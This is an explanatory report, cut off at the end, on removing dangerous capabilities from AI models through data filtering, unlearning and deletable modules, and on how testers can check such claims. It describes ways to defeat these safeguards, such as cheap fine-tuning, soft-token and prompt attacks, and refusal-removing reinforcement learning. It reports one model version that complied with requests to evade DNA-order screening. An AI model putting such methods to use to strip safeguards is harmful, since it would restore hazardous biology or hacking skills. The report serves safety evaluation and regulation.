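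Dangerous passages can also sit inside harmless documents. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 trained on English web pages and still picked up basic French from the odd French phrase in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filter individual tokens and keep the rest of the page. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

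$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{L_0^{-1}(\ell)}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, $\ell$ is that model's prediction error on medical text, and $L_0^{-1}(\ell)$ is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 when Rathi and Radford removed whole documents and more than 7,000 when they removed tokens. The token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than normal on biology, and about as well as normal on other subjects.

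### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. They tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. They had found that always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so to limit such shortcuts they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering resisted prompt attacks about as well overall as circuit breaking, an unlearning method.

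The advantage of filtering appeared when O'Brien and colleagues changed the models' weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, which suggests that the filtered models had no hidden biology knowledge to recover. They then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, even though this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood.

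This much fine-tuning is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run takes about 10 hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The $50 estimate covers only the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, which had not fully overcome the filtering when it ended. A full reversal might need more steps, but O'Brien and colleagues note that a few thousand more would add very little to the cost.

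The estimate also assumes that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. The text may be the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they think a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. WMDP was also designed to be fairly harmless, so dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But as with removing refusals, only one person has to do the work and share the result.

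### Protein models and the viruses they never saw

The data left out of some biology models is freely available. Protein language models learn to predict the amino acids in a protein much as chatbots learn to predict words, and researchers use them to design new proteins. Developers usually publish the weights and rely on filtering the training data for safety. The developers of Evo 2, a similar model for DNA, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Scale AI and its research partners found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of such models and that common techniques can recover it. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, it is hard to judge how much of the filter's effect these techniques reverse.

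Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford University and other institutions, trained both the filtered and unfiltered models themselves. They used an existing design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full set of about 50 million protein sequences and others on filtered sets. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans, 0.11% of the sequences, but they didn't train a 3-billion-parameter model with it.

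The models then had to fill in hidden amino acids, predict how mutations would affect a protein, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks on viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, but did little harm on other proteins. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for a model that had seen no viral proteins. On other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 for both.

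The losses on viral proteins were very uneven. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the lost ability to fill in amino acids. On the mutation task, performance fell by almost nothing for the family that includes influenza. A regulator who saw only the average for viruses could wrongly conclude that the filter had weakened the model on the virus that mattered most.

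To find the recovery cost, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed, until each matched the unfiltered model of its size. Filling in amino acids took the most work. At 3 billion parameters it needed 14–24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10^18 operations. They assumed that a chip runs at 34% of its top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $4 an hour. For the upper figure, that gives

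$$\frac{24 \times 10^{18}}{0.34 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 71{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 20 \text{ hours} \approx \$79$$

and the lower figure comes to $47. The range is wide because they checked this model at only four points during fine-tuning. Recovery on the mutation task was cheaper, at 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs. These prices leave out the work of finding and preparing the sequences, which Maiwald and colleagues consider reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they measured skill with viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

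Recovery takes more compute for larger models. Recovering the ability to fill in amino acids took at most 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters and 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs at 650 million. The larger models learned more from each fine-tuning step, but they started further behind their unfiltered counterparts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens recovered less of the filtered knowledge as the models grew.

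Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover the capability, relative to their original training. Rathi and Radford appear to have found the opposite. Part of the disagreement is probably because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text to train on, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. In Rathi and Radford's design, fine-tuning could fall as a share of training even if the total amount needed rose. The two studies also used different kinds of data, and neither went beyond 3 billion parameters, so they are weak guides to how much fine-tuning a model hundreds of times larger would need.

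These prices make it harder to set a budget for the stated-budget reading. Fine-tuning a well-filtered model teaches it something it never learned, so the capability was strictly absent beforehand, not suppressed. That makes a filtered model a good control model. If the budget has to stay below what a control model needs, the rule will exempt every well-filtered model, however cheaply someone could teach it the capability. This exemption is hard to defend when the data is public and the teaching costs $79. It is more reasonable if an attacker would first need expert-made data costing tens of thousands of dollars.

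### What general skill can rebuild

Filtering works best on specific facts, such as which mutations turned up in a particular experiment, because a model can't infer them from general biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked for them, while other teams who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to provoke. Specific facts come from a few documents, but a model can pick up a tendency to be rude or compliant from almost any text.

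Cyberattack skill probably falls in between. To exploit a software flaw, a model has to read code, notice the mistake, write a program that triggers it, and correct the program until it works. Ordinary programming text teaches most of this, because finding and fixing bugs takes the same skills. A model that can run its own code can also see immediately whether an attempt worked, and try again. Removing articles on how to attack software takes away shortcuts and examples but leaves these skills in place.

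The Chinese developer Moonshot AI provided the clearest production example in October 2026, with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the class of 3 trillion parameters, several hundred times the size of the models in the experiments above. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

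| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. One reason may be that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. If it filtered only the added training data, anything K3 had already learned about hacking stayed in the weights.

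K3 was already fairly capable at cyberattacks. NIST, the US standards agency, ran it ten times on a simulated company network with no active defenders, where a full attack takes 32 steps. K3 completed the attack once and on average reached step 17. NIST concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A threshold at that level would have covered K3, and K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's test, even after the cuts. Only a threshold between 81% and 90.5% on that test would separate the two versions of K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot's scores don't show how much fine-tuning might be needed to close the gap.

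Anthropic also tried to weaken a model's hacking ability during training. Tech Jack Solutions' *The Capability-Capping Pattern* reports that Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, as trained to have less offensive cyber capability than Mythos, a model it was then holding back. This doesn't show how well the training worked, because Opus 4.7 might have been worse at hacking than Mythos anyway. It would be more useful to compare Opus 4.7 with the same model trained without the measure, as Moonshot did in its test.

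An earlier experiment at Anthropic did compare filtered models with unfiltered ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful capabilities, the filtered models' lead over random guessing was about a third smaller than the unfiltered models' lead, and they kept their useful abilities. The remaining two thirds of the lead could have come from documents the classifier missed or from ordinary science.

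Maiwald and colleagues measured more directly how much of a filtered ability can be restored by training on a related skill. They fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on mutation experiments with only non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral experiments, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. An attacker without any viral sequences could therefore recover some but not all of the filtered ability.

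### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information missing from its training data if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions they wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts but did well, much like the unfiltered model, when the prompt included the relevant one.

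Web search makes this easy, because a model with a search tool can find the documents itself. As a result, a low score in a test without documents or search may not show what the finished product can do. Testers who follow the best-prompting reading should therefore let a filtered model use whatever reference material its likely misusers could get.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the information could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This objection is fair for their own test, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is less convincing when the documents are long, technical or contradictory and the user needs help applying them. A model with strong general skills could then add a lot even if it had learned none of the facts beforehand. The multiple-choice test doesn't measure that kind of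 help.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, so the two defences work well together. But an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract defeated every combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried. Because a filtered model can still use information it is given, the developer of a hosted model can keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted customers.

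### Capabilities in parts that can be deleted

Instead of discarding the dangerous text, a developer can train on it and confine what the model learns to a few parameters. Shilov and colleagues do this with a method called selective gradient masking:

1. Before training, reserve a small share of the parameters in each layer for the dangerous subject.
2. When the model reads text labelled as dangerous, let training change only the reserved parameters.
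3. When it reads text labelled as safe, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest learn to work without them.
4. When the label is uncertain, train the whole model as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

Masking handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With masking, the parameters reserved for dangerous material already specialise in the subject, so most of what the model learns from a missed document ends up in them and is removed when the developer deletes them.

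Shilov and colleagues tried the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85–92 million for models trained on filtered data and 13 million after unlearning with RMU. The method needed about 6% more computation to train the model on everything else.

Roland and colleagues use separate modules, one for each sensitive subject, attached to a shared core. The output of a layer is

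$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core and each other $E_i$ is a module. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. They trained modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that subject as one trained on filtered data, and it resisted a small fine-tuning attack about as well. A single training run produced all the combinations, whereas filtering needs a new run for each. Roland and colleagues haven't tested the method above 5 billion parameters or checked whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They also warn that no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily, which is likely to be a problem for hacking and programming.

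The main regulatory difference from filtering is that the developer still has the intact model. It can publish a version without the virology module and keep the full version for its own researchers or approved customers. Outsiders who download the stripped version have to train it on virology, but the developer only has to change $m_i$ from 0 to 1. The two versions therefore need separate findings. A regulator could assess the published weights like those of any filtered model, and apply the duties on theft, internal use and customer access to the intact version. If the rule covered only what the developer releases, the developer wouldn't have to protect the more dangerous version. If it treated the stripped version as fully capable, developers would have little reason to remove the module.

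The modules need protection too. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model, each module has about 49 million parameters, or roughly 6% of the total. If a module leaked, anyone who had downloaded the matching core could presumably add it and restore the capability without any training, and the developer couldn't fix this afterwards.

Filtering can leave a developer with an intact version as well. Moonshot must have had a version of K3.1 Pro trained on unfiltered data, because it reported that version's score of 90.5%. A regulator checking the released model would also need to ask whether Moonshot kept that version, who can use it, and how well Moonshot protects it.

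## How to test whether a capability is gone

A low score can mean that a model lacks some dangerous knowledge, or that something is hiding or blocking it. A high score after an attack is also ambiguous, because the attack may have taught the model the answers. Anyone checking a developer's claim that a capability is gone has to account for both possibilities. The procedure has seven steps, illustrated here with an invented case. The developer of a model called Wren plans to publish its weights and says that unlearning has removed the model's knowledge of hazardous virology.

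### Step 1: Fix the claim

Before testing, the tester and the developer should agree on the capability, how to measure it, the pass mark and the attacker's budget. Wren's developer decides that Wren passes if an attacker with public texts and $1,000 can't get it to answer 50% of 400 virology questions correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

This is a claim about cost. The developer has also claimed that the knowledge is no longer in the weights. One of these claims can be true while the other is false. If virology is cheap to teach, an attacker could reach 50% for $1,000 even though none of the old knowledge survived.

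Whether a test detects an unlearned capability can depend on how the answers are scored. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried an automatically generated prompt meant to bring back unlearned biology knowledge. The prompt restored almost all of the original accuracy when they scored the model's most probable answer letter, but helped little when they scored the text of the answers. They recommend testing models in the ways people will use them, including open-ended writing.

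The developer has to set the pass mark before seeing the scores, or it can pick one that the model happens to meet. For companies that keep revising their thresholds, METR (2025) suggests a workable compromise in which they share each concrete update with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses it.

### Step 2: Get access

A tester with an ordinary customer account can learn only how the finished product behaves. To test the claim made by Wren's developer, the tester needs the weights, a helpful-only version and the training records. Permission to fine-tune through the developer's service is second best, because it doesn't let the tester compress the model or edit its weights directly.

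Government testers already get versions of models with safeguards off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers attacks on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The institute disabled the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so it warns that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment.

Without training records, a tester can easily choose the wrong attack. Feng and colleagues applied unlearning to one model with multiple-choice questions and to another with full documents, then fine-tuned each on both formats. The models tended to relearn from fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know the developer's method might fine-tune on the wrong format and conclude that the knowledge is gone.

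If the developer refuses some of this access, the tester can still publish a narrower finding. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks from AI, commits to stating in its public reports when it believes its access was insufficient.

### Step 3: Set baselines

The tester needs Wren's scores from before the unlearning to know how capable the model was originally. If it scored only 30% then, a drop to 27% would not show that the unlearning had removed much.

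The tester also needs a control model, to see what the same attacks do to a model that never had the knowledge. The ideal control is the one in Ren and colleagues' definition of unlearning, a copy trained again from scratch without the unwanted material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this comparison the gold standard for earlier kinds of machine learning but computationally infeasible for modern language models. Testers have to make do with substitutes:

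- A pair of smaller models, one trained with the material and one without, is affordable, but the result may not hold at full size.
- A model older than the facts in question can't have learned them. Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5 this way, because it came out before the benchmark they were studying. This works for recent or invented facts but not for established virology.
- A similar model trained on filtered data may be the best choice for a real subject, if the filter worked.

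A poorly matched control can learn more slowly than Wren just because it is smaller or less capable. One way to check is to fine-tune both models on a harmless subject that neither knows. If Wren learns that subject faster too, its speed at learning virology isn't evidence of hidden virology knowledge.

### Step 4: Apply rising pressure

The tester starts with plain questions and moves to stronger methods until the model reaches the pass mark or the budget runs out. Many evaluations stop too early. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks, including WMDP, for using only direct, isolated questions, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has forgotten something or merely suppresses it when questioned that way.

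The next test is to change the prompt. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that giving a model five worked examples, or rewording the question in simple ways, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold.

At this stage a tester can also mistake a badly formatted answer for lost knowledge. Jang and colleagues accepted only a single letter as an answer, and an RMU model complied just 40% of the time. About 40% of those answers were correct. They scored every other reply as a guess, at 25%, so the overall score was

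$$0.4 \times 40\% + 0.6 \times 25\% = 31\%$$

The overall score looks close to chance, but the model did much better when it answered properly. Jang and colleagues also measured the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters, regardless of what it then wrote. This rarely changed the results much for their models, but it is an easy way to rule out improper answers as the cause of a low score.

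After prompting, the tester alters the model's weights without supplying any information about virology, which makes the results especially informative. One method is compression, which stores the weights at lower precision or deletes those that seem to matter least. Another is fine-tuning on unrelated text, which Doshi and Stickland found could restore almost all of a model's earlier performance. The last test is fine-tuning on virology itself, which is the strongest attack and the hardest to interpret.

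The variety of attacks matters more than their number. Che and colleagues compared how much each of eleven attacks raised the scores of different models, and found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. Attacks of the same type tended to succeed on the same models, so a tester who has tried two automated prompt searches will probably learn more from compressing the model than from a third search.

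An attack can also fail because the tester ran it badly. *TamperBench* therefore tries many configurations of each attack on each model and keeps the one that produces the most harmful answers without lowering the model's general-knowledge score by more than 10%. The limit excludes attacks that remove the safeguards but leave the model too damaged to be useful.

### Step 5: Plot score against cost

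A single score after a single attack hides how much harder a different attacker would have to work. It is better to plot every attempt by its cost and draw a line through the best score available at each price:

$$S(c) = \max_{a \,:\, \text{cost}(a) \leq c} s(a)$$

Here $s(a)$ is the model's score after attack $a$. The recovery effort is the lowest $c$ at which $S(c)$ reaches the pass mark. The tester should record computation, data and expert time separately, because an attacker may already have one of them.

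These are the invented results for Wren, with scores in percent:

| Attack | Cost | Before unlearning | Wren | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | $0 | 68 | 27 | 26 |
| Best prompt | $20 | 70 | 31 | 27 |
| Compression | $30 | 66 | 33 | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | $60 | 68 | 42 | 27 |
| Short fine-tuning on virology | $200 | 70 | 58 | 33 |
| Long fine-tuning on virology | $1,000 | 71 | 66 | 44 |

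Wren reaches 50% somewhere between $60 and $200, so the claim about cost fails. A tester who used only prompts would have stopped at 31% and passed Wren.

Developers sometimes report a ratio instead of a curve. *DETER* (2026) presents a method that actively suppresses learning about a dangerous subject during initial training. At every model size tried, the method more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning, compared with filtering alone or with RMU. The ratio helps in choosing between methods, but a regulator also needs the dollar cost of recovery. Doubling a cost of $79 raises it only to $158, which would deter hardly any attackers.

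### Step 6: Separate recovery from new teaching

Wren's 58% has two possible explanations. The fine-tuning may have uncovered knowledge that unlearning had hidden, or it may have taught Wren virology again. Only the first contradicts the claim that the knowledge is gone.

The clearest demonstration that an attack can itself supply the answer involves soft tokens. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. Someone with the weights can feed in such lists directly, as "soft tokens", and adjust them until the model produces a chosen answer. Researchers had used this method to extract supposedly unlearned facts. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a model that had never known the facts and found that it could still produce the answers.

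One study used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. It tested one version of Llama 2 that had never seen the set, another that had trained on it, and seven that had trained on it and then unlearned it by different methods. A soft-token attack needed an average of 3.07 soft tokens to force the right answers from the model that had never seen the facts, 2.95 from the model that had learned them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 from the unlearned models. None of the differences was statistically significant. An auditor who tested only the unlearned models would have concluded that all seven methods had failed, even though the attack worked about as easily on the model that had never seen the facts.

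Chen and colleagues then made models output strings of random characters, which were very unlikely to have been in any training data. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400. This works because the attacker adjusts the soft tokens separately for each question to produce an answer the attacker already has. Che and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring each attack to work on any question, so it could not be tailored to one answer.

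Prompts made of ordinary tokens might also smuggle in information. Feng and colleagues examined a 100-token prompt that had raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on fewer than 1,300 biology questions. Choosing among four options takes two bits of information, so they estimated that the correct answers amount to about

$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}$$

The model had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a 100-token prompt can hold

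$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

The prompt was long enough to contain the answers, but the attackers built it using fewer than ten questions, so they had little opportunity to encode the answers to the others.

To support their suspicion, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the questions, then used that model and seven of the questions to build a prompt. When they gave the prompt to the original model, which hadn't memorised the questions, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the prompt may simply have helped the original model use what it already knew. Building a second prompt the same way, but with the original model, would help decide between these explanations.

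Fine-tuning is the most obvious way to teach a model, and it can raise the model's accuracy even on questions about facts that the training examples don't mention. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy rose significantly on questions about other invented authors, whom it couldn't have known. The questions must have contained cues, such as a pattern in how the right answers were written.

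This doubt doesn't apply to every recovery. Feng and colleagues also cite a model unlearned with RMU, whose score on hazardous biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after fine-tuning on just five examples from outside the forget set. The original model had scored 64.4%. Those five examples can't plausibly have taught the model the answers to a third of the test.

#### Testing on independent facts

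One way to test whether a capability is gone is to fine-tune the model on some facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them, as Deeb and Roger do. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) similarly requires that the relearning text not directly provide information about the test questions.

The hard part is finding suitable questions. Deeb and Roger couldn't use the WMDP benchmark unmodified because some of its questions relied on the same information and others tested skills. For a test of general knowledge, they grouped the subjects into ten categories with little in common, then trained on some categories and tested on another. The tester should also use a model that knows neither set of answers to check whether training on one set teaches it the other, as Deeb and Roger did with invented birthdays.

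In the Wren example, suppose the tester fine-tuned on virology facts that the 400 questions didn't cover. The control's score still rose from 26% to 33% after the short run. The run taught the control something that helped on the test, perhaps a cue in the questions or some general biology, so not all of Wren's own rise can count as recovery.

#### Comparing learning curves with the control

The other remedy is to measure the leak and subtract it. Deeb and Roger object to tests that only count how many training steps a model needs to relearn something, because without a baseline nobody can tell whether a given number means hidden or absent. A control model provides that baseline. Let $s_W(c)$ and $s_C(c)$ be the scores of Wren and the control after an attack costing $c$. An estimate of the knowledge that the attack recovered is

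$$R(c) = [s_W(c) - s_W(0)] - [s_C(c) - s_C(0)]$$

After the short run on virology, Wren's score rose 31 percentage points, from 27% to 58%, while the other model's rose 7, from 26% to 33%. The difference is 24 points. If the same training would teach both models equally well, about 24 of Wren's 31 points came from knowledge it already had.

The tester can also compare the cost of training each model to the same score. Wren reached 50% for less than $200, whereas the control was still at 44% after $1,000, so the control needed at least five times as much. The comparison works best early in training, because with enough training both models would learn all the virology on the test and the gap between them would disappear.

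*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports real figures of this kind for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model made to forget some of TOFU's invented authors. In the table, a higher score means more of the forgotten material has come back, and the control is a model that never trained on that material.

| Model | Before attack | Trained on retained material | Trained on forgotten material | Trained on both |
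|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| RMU | 0.150 | 0.433 | 0.485 | 0.792 |

Training on both kinds of material raised the RMU model's score to 0.792 but barely affected the control, so the attack can't have taught the RMU model that much. Even training on the retained material alone nearly tripled the RMU model's score. Gradient ascent had the worst score of the three before the attacks but looks better than RMU after them, so ranking the two methods by their scores before the attacks would have put them in the wrong order.

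A model that relearns faster than its control probably had hidden knowledge, but one that relearns at the same speed may have had it too. Some defences work by slowing fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger point out that these can make any test based on relearning time misleading.

How much this step matters depends on the claim being tested. Wren's 24 recovered points count against the claim that the knowledge is gone, but the claim about cost fails at 58% regardless of where the knowledge came from.

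### Step 7: Report the result with its uncertainty

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For a score $s$ on $n$ questions, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

Wren's score of 58% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 53% to 63%, so Wren is clearly above 50%. The estimate of 24 recovered points is less certain because it combines four scores. If their errors are independent, the estimate has a standard error of 4.6 points and its 95% confidence interval runs from 15 to 33. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because all the models answered the same questions, and the tester can calculate it from the answers to each question.

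If Wren's best score had been 48%, the interval would have run from 43% to 53%, and the tester couldn't have confidently said that Wren was below the pass mark. The rule or the test plan should specify in advance whether an uncertain result counts for or against the developer. If a developer must prove that a capability is gone, the whole interval should lie below the mark. Adding questions narrows the interval slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. Deeb and Roger tested on 157 questions at a time, which gives a standard error of 4 points at a score of 50%.

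The formula accounts only for chance variation in which questions are on the test. Fine-tuning results also vary from run to run, so the tester should repeat important runs. Reporting only the best of many attacks also biases the score upward. If ten useless attacks each leave Wren's true score at 27%, the highest measured score will be about 30% on average. The tester can avoid this bias by using half of the questions to choose the best attack and reporting that attack's score on the other half.

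A good report on Wren would identify the version tested, the access granted, every attack tried, including the failures, and the scores of both comparison models. It would then state its finding with limits: "$200 of fine-tuning on public texts raised Wren to 58%, and a comparable model without the knowledge to 33%." If every attack had failed, the report could conclude only that none of them reached 50% for $1,000, not that the capability was gone.

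Readers also need to know what influence the developer had over a review. When METR reviewed OpenAI's methods, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to the company for approval. METR disclosed this and said it made one material edit, removing a reference to a confidential draft, which did not change its conclusions.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers had usually tested open-weight models as released, often by counting refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. They assumed that the attacker had expertise in machine learning, could collect specialised data and could spend millions of dollars on computation, but couldn't build a comparable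 model from scratch.

They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. One stage rewarded compliance with unsafe requests and brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. For biology, they then trained the model on specialised questions while it searched the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges that required finding a hidden piece of text.

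A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. They also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with human experts where they had expert scores.

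In OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It remained below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. In outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. On professional-level hacking challenges, fine-tuning produced at most a slight improvement, within the margin of error, and no model succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

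The test by Wallace and colleagues is strong evidence about what fine-tuning could do at the time, because few attackers would have had OpenAI's training methods or a comparable budget. They were testing the most the model could be made to do, so they did not need to distinguish recovering a capability from teaching a new one. A low score after fine-tuning is reassuring in either case.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues didn't train the model on the removed documents, and they acknowledge that doing so might have raised its scores further. This gap matters for suppressed capabilities. They did compare the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved, and found no clear difference in biology. Restoring the data may therefore gain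 an attacker little, but the result also suggests that halving it had little effect.

The comparison with other open-weight models is weaker because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those models in the same way, and so underestimated their capabilities. The comparison also can't show whether a model crosses a fixed threshold. They point out that a series of releases could each add only a little risk but together reach a dangerous level.

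Outsiders also couldn't check the final judgement. METR reviewed the method but not the decision to release the weights, and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. The thresholds matter because o3, the model used for comparison, was itself close to High according to METR, having beaten experts on three of four biology tests. Readers can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

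### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and kept the weights private. OpenAI rated the model High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Before the release, it gave SecureBio several versions of the same underlying model. Some had all the safeguards planned for customers, others had the biology classifiers switched off but could still refuse requests, and a "railfree" version had no biological safeguards.

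SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that the safeguards had little effect on the model's underlying knowledge. On a test of practical virology, four versions of the model scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The scores exclude questions that a version refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than how much help a customer would get.

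The difference appeared in a task about evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders for dangerous sequences:

| Version | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| All customer safeguards | 100% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Railfree | 0% |

The railfree version scored 69.8% on this task. A tester with access to only the customer version would have seen refusals every time and learned nothing about this ability.

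Testing the intermediate version revealed a different problem. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test even with the classifiers off. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none, so the classifiers were its only real protection on this task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Testing only the railfree and customer versions would have missed the fault, because the railfree version is meant to comply and the classifiers hid the problem in the customer version.

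SecureBio's results show that the model still had the capability when safeguards made the product refuse. They don't show the most the model could do, because SecureBio used question sets, agent tasks, refusal tests and conversations with virologists, but no fine-tuning. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model to do more, so the railfree scores are a minimum for that case. The results also don't show how much work it would take to get past the customer safeguards.

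SecureBio also had little time. It got access on 26 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, 15 working days after it started. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

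## What testing cannot prove

A tester who follows all seven steps and finds nothing has shown only that certain attacks failed. The best score the tester reached is a lower bound on what the model can do:

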